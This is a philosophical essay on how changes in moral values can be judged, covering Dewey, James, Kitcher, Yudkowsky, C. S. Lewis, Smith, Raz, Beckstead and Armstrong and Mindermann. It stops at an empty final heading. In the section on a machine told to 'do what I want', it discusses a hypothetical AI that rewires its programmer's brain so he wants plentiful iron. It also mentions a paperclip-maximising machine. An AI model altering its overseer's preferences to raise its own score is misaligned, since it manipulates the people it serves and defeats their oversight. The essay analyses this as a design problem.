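A critic may say that a provisional value isn't much use against a massacre. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners needs to be sure that he mustn't. If he thinks of the rule against it as merely the best one so far, he might wonder whether this case overturns it.

How firmly a person holds a rule is separate from whether he thinks it is final. He holds it firmly if it would take a lot to make him break it, and he thinks it is final if he believes nobody could ever have good reason to revise it. Airline pilots follow their landing checklists strictly. They know the airline will probably issue a new version next year, but they don't skip an item on the approach because the new version might leave it out. Conversely, a man can be certain that adultery is wrong in every possible world and still commit it regularly.

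Dewey says that many principles have a long record behind them, and that to disregard those lightly would be "the height of foolishness". Few rules have a longer or bloodier record in their favour than the one against killing people who have surrendered. A soldier tempted to break it is also in about the worst position to revise it, because he is frightened, his friends are angry, and nobody will consult the prisoners. Dewey observes that the plea of "just this once" and the wish for secrecy come with every passionate desire. He admires Kant's test of whether you would be willing for everyone to act as you propose to, because it makes it harder for people to treat themselves as exceptions.

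In *William James and Moral Objectivity*, the philosopher Ruth Anna Putnam says that people who give in to temptation tend to tell themselves that what they failed to do wasn't really their duty. She concludes that to withstand serious temptation, people need the norms that govern their conduct to be more than their own feelings. A tempted person who thinks of her norms as provisional does have one more excuse. But she can be bound by a revisable rule without being free to revise it in her own favour when tempted, as a pilot is bound by a checklist that someone else wrote.

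James is more exposed to the objection than Dewey. He says that there are no absolute evils, and that the highest ethical life consists in breaking rules that have grown too narrow. He thinks anyone prepared to stake his own life and character on the experiment may try it. That condition protects people less than it seems to, because those who commit atrocities mostly stake other people's lives.

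James concedes part of the objection as a matter of psychology. He distinguishes an easy-going mood, in which people mainly try to avoid present ills, from a "strenuous" one, in which they will bear almost anything for a greater ideal. He thinks the strenuous mood reaches full strength only in people who believe that a God is among those making claims on them. *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Ethics* argues that this part of the essay contains a practical argument for faith that deserves to be taken seriously, though earlier interpreters have tended to ignore it or play it down.

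But James also says that people in the strenuous mood are cruel to lesser claims and take a stern joy in it. The belief that one's values are final can make the soldier who refuses to fire more resolute, but it can do the same for the officer who orders him to, as it did for the bishops at Vienne.

People who hold their values provisionally still can't guarantee that no good argument for shooting prisoners will ever turn up. They can say that they have no idea what such an argument would look like, and that they would be deeply suspicious of anyone who claimed to have one. Some people will find this inadequate because they think a decent person regards certain acts as unthinkable. But it is hard to see how holding that view would change what the soldier does.

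### Progress without a destination

It is harder to explain why a change of values should ever count as progress. If ethics has no final truth to approach, it seems that people just replace one set of values with another and naturally think well of the new set.

Jef Allbright argued for a view of this sort on transhumanist mailing lists from 2004 to about 2010. He thinks people count actions as increasingly moral when they promote values that cohere over a widening context, by methods that work over a widening range of consequences. The consequences then select among the values and methods, and the process repeats. He doesn't believe anyone can judge from outside all perspectives. Moral judgements seem objective, he says, because people share so much of their evolutionary history and therefore so many of their values.

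A remote village might value both hospitality and keeping strangers out. The two values rarely conflict until someone builds a road, after which they conflict every week and the villagers have to reconcile them. This plausibly explains how values come under pressure to change. But the villagers could achieve coherence by welcoming travellers or by robbing them, and a village that robs travellers may well prosper. "Selection" could mean only that certain values survive, in which case those values needn't be better. If it means that people judge the consequences and keep the values they approve of, they need a standard to judge by.

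Kitcher agrees that ethics has no fixed goal, but he denies that progress requires one. A traveller makes progress by getting closer to her destination, but a young violinist makes progress by overcoming faults in her technique and learning to play more pieces, even though there is no perfect violinist she is coming to resemble. Similarly, nobody can say exactly what perfect health would be, yet everyone can tell that a patient who has recovered from pneumonia is better off. Kitcher thinks societies make moral progress in the same way, by getting away from problems rather than closer to a goal.

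That only helps if he can say what a moral problem is. His test is an imaginary conversation that includes representatives of everyone affected and relies on the best available factual information. Everyone in it tries to see things from the others' points of view and adjusts their own attitudes in response. A situation is a problem if these people would agree that it needs to change, and a change is justified if they would endorse it. For the change to count as progress in the full sense, the verdict must also last as later people continue the inquiry by the same method or by improved methods developed from it.

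To see why he needs the last requirement, suppose a town bans Sunday trading because shop workers complain that they never see their families. Ten years later it lifts the ban because people who work all week complain that they can't buy food. Ten years after that, the shop workers complain again. Each change solves a real problem, but the town keeps alternating between the same two rules. Kitcher doesn't have to call this progress, because no verdict lasts. He would also want the shop workers and the shoppers to discuss the problem together, because they might have found an arrangement both could live with.

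The test also improves on James's method of listening for complaints. A government can silence complaints by jailing everyone who makes them, but that silence wouldn't satisfy Kitcher's conditions. Other people don't complain because they have accepted the place that others assigned to them. Kitcher thinks this happened in all three of his main examples of moral progress: the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women, and the acceptance of same-sex love. He therefore wants societies to review regularly which ways of life they consider suitable for which people, and to let people try the ones they have been denied. However, his test allows an imaginary conversation to overrule a woman who says she is happy as she is. He accepts this, but it gives a lot of power to whoever claims to know how the conversation would go.

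Kitcher first defends this test by arguing that his three examples went forward roughly as it would suggest. Sufferers protested, others corrected factual mistakes, and people who had come to see things from the sufferers' side spoke up for them. Whether moral history in general fits this pattern is a separate question. But Kitcher picked these examples because he already regarded them as progress. A planter in 1850 might have chosen different examples and drawn a different method from them.

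His second argument is meant to avoid this problem. Kitcher conjectures that morality began between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago, in bands of perhaps forty to seventy people who cared about one another enough to live together, but not enough to avoid constant quarrels. They invented rules to make up for this limited care. On this account, morality is a social technology for dealing with people's limited responsiveness to each other, and whether it passes the test is an objective matter, like whether a key fits a lock.

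Even if this history is true, it doesn't establish enough. The early rules protected members of the band, and a band might have reduced its quarrels just as well by terrorising its weakest members or uniting against its neighbours. Kitcher insists that the underlying problem was always the lack of responsiveness, and that the quarrels were only symptoms. But a chief who wanted peace in the camp would have said the quarrels were the problem. To side with Kitcher, you have to think already that other people's concerns matter in themselves, even when those people are too weak to make trouble.

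The comparison with medicine has the same limit. Doctors don't need a definition of perfect health, but they couldn't tell recovery from decline without a view about whether pain and early death are bad for people. Moral progress likewise needs a standard, even though Kitcher shows that it doesn't need a destination. His standard is that everyone affected deserves a hearing from people who are really trying to understand them. It is attractive, and he is willing to see people revise it, but they would have to start by using it. A Homeric chief who saw no reason to listen to his captives could reject it without contradicting himself.

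## By what standard, if not our own, could a change of values be judged?

People who condemn the chief for refusing to listen to his captives are judging him by a standard he doesn't hold, and Yudkowsky thinks that standard can only be their own.

His argument in *Value is Fragile* is short. To call a change of values an improvement, you need a criterion of improvement. The criterion has to exist in some physical form if it is to affect what anyone does, and Yudkowsky thinks the only place it exists is in human brains. A future that has thrown off human values has therefore not moved on to better ones, because nothing is left in it that would steer towards "better". (He also claims that losing even one component of human values could make the future worthless, but the argument about criteria doesn't depend on that.)

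Some readers hope for a future more wonderful than human values could describe. Yudkowsky replies that the wish for variety and surprise is itself a human value, and that only some humans have it. His usual example of a mind without it is a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips. Greater intelligence would not make the machine reject this goal as silly and choose another, because judging a goal silly requires a standard, and the machine's only standard is the number of paperclips.

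The argument conflates the claim that only human brains contain the criterion with the claim that the criterion is correct only because they contain it. A moral realist can say that morality is like arithmetic. If everybody forgot how to multiply, nobody would work out that 7 times 13 is 91, but it would still be 91. She can accept the first claim and agree with Yudkowsky that little good will come of a future in which nobody has any moral sense. She disagrees with him only about the second claim, which his practical advice doesn't depend on.

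### A machine that does what you want

One objection to defining "better" as "better by our values" is that changing what people want would then seem to change what is right, so that anything could become right if enough people came to want it. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) restates this objection as a problem about machines.

Suppose a programmer gives a powerful machine the goal "do what I want", and the machine scores outcomes by multiplying how much of a thing exists by how strongly the programmer wants it. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong desire counts twice as much as a weak one, so twenty units of something the programmer weakly wants score 20, and thirty units of something he strongly wants score 60. If he weakly wants something scarce, the machine could work hard to supply it, or it could alter his brain so that he strongly wants iron atoms, which are plentiful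 and very stable, and then give him iron. The second plan scores higher, and the programmer will be delighted with the iron once his brain has been altered.

Yudkowsky says nobody can patch this design. If you forbid the machine to alter the programmer, it can't even talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If you forbid particular methods, it has a reason to look for others. One reader proposed defining the programmer's wants as those he had before the machine started running. This seems to remove the incentive to rewire him, but the machine would then keep serving his old wants after he had learned better, so the repair gives up too much.

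In his own diagnosis, Yudkowsky compares two calculators. If you press 2, + and 3 on an ordinary calculator, it computes 2 + 3, so any output except 5 is a fault. The other calculator computes what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct.

He thinks moral judgement resembles the ordinary calculator. People who wonder what they should do are asking a question, not predicting what they will decide. The question is something like how to keep their friends from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, along with perhaps a thousand other things. "Right" refers to the answer, and the question stays the same even if somebody tampers with their wishes, which is what he means by a fixed computation. People can't inspect their own minds well enough to write the whole question out, so they can be mistaken even about what they are asking.

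A reader objected that people do sometimes try to want what is easy to get. Ascetics train themselves to, and few of us would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader answered that such people change their tastes for the sake of something they already value more deeply. That answer is convincing for the juice but less so for ascetics, who may end up caring about quite different things. Still, someone who wants to be healthy already has a reason to take the juice pill, whereas the programmer has no prior reason to start longing for iron.

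### The pill that makes killing seem right

Readers of the post also discussed a worse pill, which makes people think it is right to kill. You would refuse it because people would die, and you would be judging by the values you have now. If "right" meant whatever you come to want, you would have no moral reason to refuse, since killing would be right once you had taken the pill, but almost nobody reasons this way. If someone forced you to take it, you would want your friends to restrain you, even if you later protested sincerely that they were violating your convictions.

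One reader, Tom McCabe, imagined somebody reprogramming all of humanity, including the victims, to like murder. He asked whether a benevolent machine should change everyone back, stop the murders by force, or create more people to be murdered. Another reader wanted it to change everyone back, or at least stop the killing, and said he wouldn't take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. McCabe warned him that a man from 1800, transported to the present, might dismiss every argument against slavery in the same way. The other reader replied that if he knew anything about morality, he knew that murder was wrong.

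McCabe's warning is a good one, but the two cases differ in how people came by their new values. Abolitionists could describe what slavery did to the slaves and ask a slave owner whether he would accept it for himself or his children. He could consider this using standards he already applied elsewhere, whereas the pill changes people's values without giving them anything to consider.

Yudkowsky approves of changes in his values that come from learning a fact, and says that a person can reject a change caused by a drug. But he admits that this is itself a moral judgement, and that some religious fundamentalists may value never changing at all. He also says that he would trust some machines to give him drugs, but would not trust others to tell him true facts. A clever enough persuader could change someone's values considerably just by choosing which facts to mention.

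The idea that values may be changed by arguments but not by drugs is therefore only a rule of thumb. A woman with severe depression might take a drug, begin to care about her friends again, and reasonably say that it had restored her own values. A propagandist, meanwhile, can turn people against their neighbours without lying. A change of values should be judged by whether the person, by her earlier standards, would have approved of how it happened.

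### Fixing what "good" refers to

David Lewis puts this more exactly in *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first presented in 1989), where he counts something as a value just when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. His definition leaves open who "we" are and which conditions are ideal.

The pill seems to pose a problem for this definition, because if everyone took it and its effects survived under ideal conditions, killing would become a value. One possible repair is to tie the definition to the dispositions we *actually* have. Suppose a country defines the foot as the length of the king's foot. If "the king" means whoever is on the throne, a house's height in feet can change with each new king. If it means the king who reigned when people adopted the rule, the height in feet stays the same. Philosophers call the second kind of definition rigid, because the term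 refers to the same thing even when people use it to discuss changed circumstances. With a rigid definition of "value", the pill changes what people want without making killing good.

Most people want that verdict, but it probably does not remove their worry. People who grew up with the effects of the pill could adopt the same definition, with "actual dispositions" meaning their own. They could then say, truly in their sense of "good", that killing is good and that anyone who cured them would be doing harm. The revised definition settles what our word refers to, but it gives us no reason to think that we were luckier in our dispositions than they were.

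In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from the same symposium, Smith (1989) explains why this is so unsettling. Someone who loves Leningrad can't sensibly disapprove of a Berliner for preferring Berlin. They may dislike each other, but neither has made a mistake. Smith is annoyed by people who grin constantly, and he would readily get rid of this dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive. He asks why, if people who care nothing for justice make no mistake either, he should take his dislike of them any more seriously than his dislike of grinning. Smith thinks it doesn't help to reply that he also dislikes the possible versions of himself who don't care about justice, and so can't seriously consider becoming one of them. Some of those other selves would dislike him for caring, which leaves his dislike as arbitrary as before.

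Smith concludes that moral disapproval makes sense only if reason requires moral concern. This would take valid principles, such as one stating that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is at least to that extent desirable. Someone who accepted that they could relieve the pain but not that doing so was to that extent desirable would then be reasoning badly, like someone who wants an end but sees no point in the means. Smith quotes David Lewis, who denies that it helps to relabel the disposition to value genuine values as part of "rationality". Smith disagrees, but he gives only the form a rational defence of morality would take. He grants that there may be no valid principles of this kind, in which case judgements that acts are right would strictly speaking be false, unless we settled for a humbler idea of rightness.

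Yudkowsky's view looks like another attempt to fix a reference, and several philosophers have told him it resembles rigid designation, but he rejects the comparison in *By Which It May Be Judged*, a 2012 post. In his example, three people come upon a pie that nobody owns. One wants it all, another says a third each is fair, and the third says a fair division would take everyone's idea of fairness into account. Yudkowsky thinks a third each is fair and the last proposal is circular, since it defines "fair" as whatever people think is fair. But he doesn't claim that the word has to mean equal division. If you say "numbers" and your listener thinks of geometry, she has attached the word to a different subject, but nothing she thinks is false. He says he cares about fairness itself and not the word, so a theory of how words refer is irrelevant.

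He also denies that he is an anti-realist. He regards rightness as a matter of logic, like the fact that 2 times 3 is 6, which is why nobody could make it good to slaughter babies by altering a physical object, including a brain. He gets a pleasant sense of elegance from short, general proofs. If a surgeon rewired him to get it from proofs with lots of vowels, those proofs would be no more elegant, and he suspects that the feeling itself would be different. Likewise, he thinks the paperclip machine is calculating something other than what is right, rather than holding a mistaken opinion about it.

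Yudkowsky's position sits awkwardly between realism and anti-realism, though a reader of the 2008 post told him that its usual name is anti-realism. He thinks moral truths don't depend on anyone's opinion, but human nature determines which of the countless logical truths we are talking about when we say "right". The paperclip machine has a different question, with equally objective answers. If someone asks why we should care about our question instead, Yudkowsky replies that "should" already takes its meaning from ours. This is consistent, and he acknowledges that it is circular. But Smith wanted to be able to say that the murder-lovers had made a mistake, and Yudkowsky can say only that they are doing something terrible.

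### Could the standard lie outside us?

A realist regards human values as evidence about what is right, much as eyesight is evidence about what is in a room. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis (1944) says he didn't enjoy the company of small children, but he considered this a defect in himself, like being tone deaf, because he thought children really were delightful.

Yudkowsky attacks the idea of an external standard in *The Moral Void*, also from 2008. He imagines that morality is written on a stone tablet in the structure of the universe, and that the tablet says "Pain Is Good". He asks readers what they would have wished it said, and suggests they do that instead. One reader gave the realist's reply that if the tablet praised pain, he would conclude that his intuition about pain was mistaken, because that is what it means to believe in an objective morality. The reader added that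 if he could write his own tablet, so could a psychopath.

Yudkowsky describes a 1966 study by the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin to show how easily an outside authority can override people's moral judgement. Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story in which Joshua's army kills everyone in Jericho, and 66% approved of what Joshua did. Another 168 children read the same story about a General Lin in ancient China, and only 7% approved. Belief in a divine command may not explain the whole gap, because Joshua was also a hero of the children's own people and they might have excused him out of loyalty.

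However, the realist doesn't have to accept the tablet immediately. If a thermometer reads 80 degrees in a bucket of ice, you throw away the thermometer. Before she trusted the tablet, she would want some reason to think its author knew about morality, and she could hardly avoid checking its claims about cases where she was already confident. So in practice she also starts from present values when she judges a change. Unlike Yudkowsky, she thinks everyone's values might still be wrong after the most careful revision. But it is hard to explain how people could ever discover such moral facts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written against realism, considers this the strongest objection to it, though he is less confident because a similar objection applies to mathematics.

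Street's constructivism is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Street thinks people can get moral facts wrong by reasoning badly, but that nothing beyond their attitudes could show that they were all wrong. The two views differ on a species that had evolved differently. Street would say that it had different moral facts, whereas Yudkowsky says that its members wouldn't be thinking about morality.

In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) proposes a standard between one that exists only in our minds and one that is independent of everyone. He argues that some values arise only when people have a practice that sustains them. Nobody could conduct an opera well before there were operas, and Raz finds it odd to think that Haydn merely discovered an already existing kind of excellence in string quartets. Yet once such a value exists, it applies everywhere, even to people who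 have never heard of it, and it can outlast the practice that created it, as when we admire a Greek tragedy today.

This doesn't commit Raz to approving of whatever a society admires. A practice is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of value, and the practices that gave us friendship also gave us new ways to betray a friend. People may use every concept, fact and argument they have to tell the good from the bad. He exempts some values from the theory, including freedom and the value of people, which need no practice to exist. He agrees that a visitor to Rome should in some matters do as the Romans do, but thinks such local standards bind people only because universal principles support them.

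If Raz is right, people in the year 3000 may have kinds of excellence that are as unknown to us as opera was to Homer. No list of present values could rank them, so we can't judge the future by a finished list. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he expects a good future to contain pleasures he couldn't understand. But it counts against the idea that our brains already contain everything needed to recognise improvement, because some of it may not exist yet.

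### Criticising a tradition from inside

C. S. Lewis wrote *The Abolition of Man* in response to a school textbook's claim that a person who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing her own feelings. He suspected that people who debunk traditional values this way never think to debunk their own. He imagines an "Innovator" who wants to replace sentiment with a rational basis for ethics, and asks how this man could persuade anyone to die for a good cause.

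The Innovator can't appeal to honour or love to justify dying for the community, because he has dismissed both as sentiment. He may say that such deaths are useful to the community, but this fact gives nobody a reason to die unless the community ought to be preserved. He may then appeal to an instinct to preserve the species. C. S. Lewis doubts that ordinary people have such an instinct. Even if they do, they have other instincts that conflict with it, and appealing to one of them can't settle which they should follow.

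C. S. Lewis uses "the Tao" to mean a moral tradition that he believes all civilisations broadly share. He argues that it already contains all the principles the Innovator needs, such as a duty to do good to everyone, so anyone who attacks one part of it has to rely on another. In a passage that Goggans quotes, he also describes ideologies that claim to be new as fragments of the Tao, torn from their context and exaggerated out of all proportion.

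Lewis thinks one position escapes this argument. According to Lewisiana's online summary of *The Abolition of Man*, a person can reject the whole idea of value and treat people's sense of what they ought to do as a natural phenomenon to be controlled. That rejection doesn't depend on any value, but someone who takes this position can't call the results an improvement.

Up to this point C. S. Lewis, a Christian and a realist, largely agrees with Yudkowsky, who is not religious and does not believe in a standard outside human beings. Lewis then goes further, arguing that the part of the tradition the Innovator rejects has the same authority as the part he keeps. The same tradition tells us to care for our descendants and to honour our ancestors, and Lewis asks by what right we accept the first duty and reject the second.

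We can use some of our values to correct others without having to accept or reject them all. If an old map shows the same church on both banks of a river, a surveyor can use the roads and hills around it to work out which church is the mistake. She relies on the rest of the map to correct the error. Theologians loosened the ban on usury in much the same way, by comparing the contracts they condemned with others they already allowed.

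Carlsmith suggests that C. S. Lewis's demand for criticism from inside could mean several things. The least controversial reading, which is hard to deny, is that anyone who argues about morality has to give existing moral intuitions some provisional weight. At times Lewis seems to want much more, giving the whole of traditional morality absolute authority and allowing only people who have grasped its spirit to change it. That would leave reform to people the tradition already considers wise, who are often the last to see its faults.

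Yudkowsky's argument that we must judge by our own standards does not imply that our present verdicts must stand, because those verdicts can be wrong by our own standards. The philosopher Toby Ord, questioning Yudkowsky about the 2008 post, imagined a woman called Mary who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. He asked which of these aims determines what she should do. Yudkowsky answered that the moral question Mary is asking includes both her present aim and her responsiveness to those arguments. What she should do therefore depends on where the arguments would lead her, and it may well be to promote everyone's pleasure. If so, she could judge by her own standard and discover that she had been wrong for years.

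Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows only that a case for changing our values must start from something we already accept if it is to persuade us that the change is an improvement. Someone who sees today's values as a stage in moral development can agree.

### Descendants who disagree with us

In the 2010 online debate, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said that human values had always changed and would keep changing, partly because of new technology. The economist Robin Hanson thought it would be acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

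Vladimir Nesov accused people who accept a change of values of making peace with a loss because it was hard to prevent. He compared them to people who decide that death must be good because everybody dies. Something can be unavoidable and still be bad. He argued that if people with different values shape the future, it will be worse by our values than it could have been, whether the change takes a thousand years or happens overnight.

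Nesov is right to separate the two questions. People's values are about more than their own experiences, so it is no answer to say that we will all be dead by then. Hardly anyone, for example, would accept a thousand dollars a year for life if it meant someone would torture their family a minute after their own death.

But Nesov's conclusion assumes that our values are only about outcomes, when some are about who makes decisions and how. One person who replied to him said he wants future decisions to be made by people who have seen the future and thought about it. If our descendants change their minds for such reasons, they may be doing just what he would want. Nesov's argument is much stronger against value drift, in which values change without anyone learning or reasoning about anything. Even then, Hanson could reply, in keeping with his "if not ideal", that a person can regret some drift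 and still think it not worth preventing.

Another reply to Nesov mentioned puberty. It gives people strong new desires without any reasoning, yet few adults want to be rid of them. This suggests that we can approve of a change in values that reasoning didn't produce. But those adults are judging by standards that puberty helped give them, and a man who has taken the murder pill is equally pleased with his new values.

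### When the revision standards change

The standards people use to revise their values include their views about which arguments are relevant and whom to believe. Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments can change these standards too. Ord asked him about a case where your present standards approve of the ones you will have in ten years, and those approve of the ones you will have in twenty, but your present standards don't approve of the ones you will have in twenty. Have two good changes added up to a bad one? Yudkowsky replied that this was progress, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation.

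Each generation's approval of the next one's choices can't, on its own, distinguish progress from corruption. Imagine a woman who believes that politics is for men but is glad to see her daughter go to university. The daughter is glad to see her own daughter stand for parliament, and the grandmother is appalled. In another family, the grandmother would never read someone else's letters, but she accepts it when her daughter, a judge, allows the police to open a murder suspect's. The judge's daughter becomes a minister and has machines read everybody's letters, which the judge accepts and the grandmother finds appalling. The pattern of approval is the same in both families, but most people will think that the first improved and the second went wrong.

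Changing whose standards we use doesn't help much. If we judge by the grandmothers' standards, the first family went wrong too. If we judge by the granddaughters' standards, every change that people end up liking is an improvement, just as every output of the second calculator is correct. If each generation judges only the next step, both families pass, and a patient manipulator might lead somebody to the murder pill through a hundred stages that each seemed acceptable at the time.

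Yudkowsky's solution is to include the rules for change in the starting point. A person begins with certain values and with certain ways of responding to arguments. As long as her values change in ways that this starting point allows, she stays within the same moral framework, and he says that this makes the change good more or less by definition. He thinks that we share a framework with the ancient Greeks but not with a paperclip machine. He admits that the same person might arrive at different values if she heard the same arguments in a different order, and that choosing between these outcomes would take a further moral judgement. (His proposal for machines, coherent extrapolated volition, is partly an attempt to deal with this.)

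This is enough to rule out the murder pill, since hardly anyone begins with standards that would welcome it. It is less helpful with the two families, because both grandmothers' standards allowed the first step. To tell them apart, we would have to look at the reasons for each step. The candidate might point out that women have governed about as well as men, which bears on her grandmother's belief and is something her grandmother could check. If the minister can say only that people have got used to the change, she has given her grandmother no reason for it. But she might also say that the machines have prevented several murders. Her grandmother would then have to weigh those lives against everyone's privacy, and her original standards may not cover how to do that.

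Carlsmith describes a parent who wonders whether to teach a small child to share. On reflection, the child might turn out to be a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and despise the lesson. But a small child probably has no settled values for the parent to discover, so the parent has to help create them. Carlsmith thinks this makes it hard for anti-realists to explain how moral teaching differs from conditioning, though he denies that it makes every parent a tyrant. A realist can at least say that a teacher aims at the truth, but so do teachers who are sincerely wrong, and their pupils may grow up unable to recognize the error.

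Anyone whose standards for revising values have gone wrong faces the same difficulty, because she would use those standards to look for the fault. A man who has taken the murder pill can examine his conscience carefully and still find nothing wrong. His friends will notice at once, unless they have taken the pill too.

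## Can general principles be drawn from limited moral experience?

Even someone with sound moral standards has applied them to only a limited range of cases. To judge a case outside that range, she needs a general principle that connects it to the cases she has already judged. But several principles may fit those earlier cases and imply different judgments about the new one.

Deriving general moral principles from particular cases is like drawing a curve through points on a graph. The points are judgements about those cases, such as that it would be wrong to rob a beggar. The curve is a general rule that agrees with these judgements, and people use it to decide cases where they have no judgement yet, or none they trust. Using the rule outside the range of the original cases is extrapolation.

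### Two rules for saving lives

Imagine that Anna and Ben run a fund for emergency rescues. (The figures in this example are invented.) None of the emergencies they have dealt with so far put more than fifty lives at stake. Anna values saving n lives at n. Ben values it at

1000(1 − e^(−n/1000)),

where e is about 2.718. His figure goes up by almost one for each of the first few lives, then more and more slowly, and it never quite reaches 1,000. When the outcome is uncertain, both of them multiply the value of success by its probability.

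Anna values saving fifty lives at 50 and Ben values it at 48.8, a difference of about 2.5%. If they can either save five people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving fifty, Anna compares 5 with 25 and Ben compares 5 with 24.4, so both take the chance. They could work together for years believing they shared a principle.

Then they have to choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 10,000. Anna values the certain option at 1,000 and the gamble at 5,000, so she wants to take the chance. Ben values them at 632 and 500, so he wants the certainty. She values saving 10,000 lives ten times as much as he does.

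They could have discovered this earlier only if their moral judgements had been more precise than anyone's are. Given a choice between saving 25 lives for certain and a 50% chance of saving 50, Anna is indifferent, while Ben slightly prefers the certain 25. If the gamble might save 51, both prefer it. Ruling out Ben's exact formula wouldn't help much either, because his ceiling of 1,000 is only one possibility. With a ceiling of a million, he would agree with Anna here and disagree with her about some larger disaster.

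Both rules have uncomfortable implications as the numbers grow. Anna would abandon 7,000 people she could certainly save for a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion. Ben would rather save 10,000 people for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving a million. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead (2013) calls views like Anna's reckless and views like Ben's timid. He argues that anyone who rejects both kinds of view must rank options in a circle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first.

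### Noisy judgements and biased compasses

A rule that agrees with every judgement people have made may be worse than one that misses a few. You can always draw a curve with enough bends to pass through a consistent set of points, but it usually predicts other points poorly, because the bends reproduce every error in the measurements. Statisticians call this overfitting. Beckstead thinks this applies literally to moral theories, since intuitions contain errors too.

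He recommends a Bayesian method. You first estimate how plausible each theory is, based on its simplicity, your views about the nature of morality, and your hunches. You then estimate how likely people would be to have the intuitions they do if the theory were true, allowing for the mistakes you expect them to make. The theory's score is the product of these two estimates. The more mistakes you expect, the less the intuitions should change your initial estimate.

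Beckstead argues that if moral intuitions are systematically biased, ten variations on one counterexample are hardly better evidence against a theory than the original. Random errors average out, so if a compass is as likely to err to the left as to the right, you can find north by taking many readings. But if someone takes a single reading from that compass and sets another to point roughly in that direction, the second compass's readings will cluster around the same error, however many you take.

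He has some evidence that they are. In one experiment he cites, people who considered only one figure at a time would pay essentially no more to spare a large number of people from passing a kidney stone than to spare a much smaller number. He reports that people react similarly to other harms, even when one is ten or a hundred times as large as another. In Anna and Ben's case, someone who thinks about the large disaster may feel drawn to the certain 1,000 and take that feeling as support for Ben. But she may feel that way only because she hasn't taken in how much larger 10,000 is than 1,000, and then her feeling would be poor evidence for Ben's rule.

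Philosophers sometimes object that a theory can be no more plausible than its least plausible implication. Beckstead replies by considering an intuition from a process that is right 60% of the time. If a theory contradicts this intuition but fits nearly everything else, and no rival does as well, it may be more reasonable to conclude that the intuition is one of the process's mistakes. That seems right, but the argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to ignore his conscience. An official with an elegant theory of why some villagers must leave their valley could use it to dismiss his own horror at evicting them.

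### Where measures of the good come apart

Even judgements without errors can leave a question open. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. He thinks happiness is similar. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people's lives are.

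A child learns what "happy" means from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. These cases don't show whether the word refers to being satisfied with life or to enjoying it. Two children could learn different meanings without misunderstanding their lessons, and not notice the difference until somebody asked them whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

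Alexander believes that people learn about right and wrong in much the same way. Under all the main moral systems, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, and a system sounds plausible partly because it gets such cases right. But taken to extremes, he jokes, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would mean singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track as far as West Oakland before ending up on opposite sides of the map.

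Alexander admits that the trains are a better comparison than the strong men. The man with the strongest grip still has a very strong arm, but each of these futures would appal the people who wanted the other. Anna and Ben are more like the strong men, because they both think it is better to save more people and disagree only about which risks are worth taking. The harm from a wrong extrapolation therefore depends on the kind of disagreement it hides.

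Moral systems can also conflict within one person. If her idea of goodness is roughly "whatever all these systems recommend", then once they recommend different things she will find every recommendation repugnant. Examining her values more carefully may not help, because they may contain no answer. This is a problem for moral realists too, because even if moral facts exist, a realist has to find them using the same easy cases as everyone else. Alexander is too generous when he says that the problem affects only ethical subjectivists like himself, and that someone who believes in moral facts can simply do what is actually ethical.

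### What a record of choices leaves out

People in the future might try to learn our values from what we did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a complete record of our actions would not be enough. In their model, an observer sees only an agent's actions, which depend on both a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases.

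A woman visits her mother every Sunday, and four different explanations predict every visit. She may want to see her mother and plan sensibly. She may hate the visits but be so perverse that she always does the opposite of what she wants. She may want nothing and act purely out of habit. Or her only aim may be to do, at each moment, exactly what she does.

The obvious response, choosing the simplest explanation, does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Putting a minus sign in front of her wants and another in front of her planning turns the sensible explanation into the perverse one, and adds almost nothing to the program. The explanations on which she has no wants, or trivial ones, are about as short as any could be, because they do little more than restate her behaviour.

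They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than these, since it has to specify exactly how people go wrong, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

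More observation wouldn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the woman would do in every situation. This makes her case worse than Anna and Ben's, since a single new disaster was enough to tell them apart.

People nevertheless guess each other's wishes all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. If our descendants still share them, they can probably learn a good deal about our values from our letters and bank statements. But the assumptions vary somewhat even now. In one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

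### Extending a value to a new world

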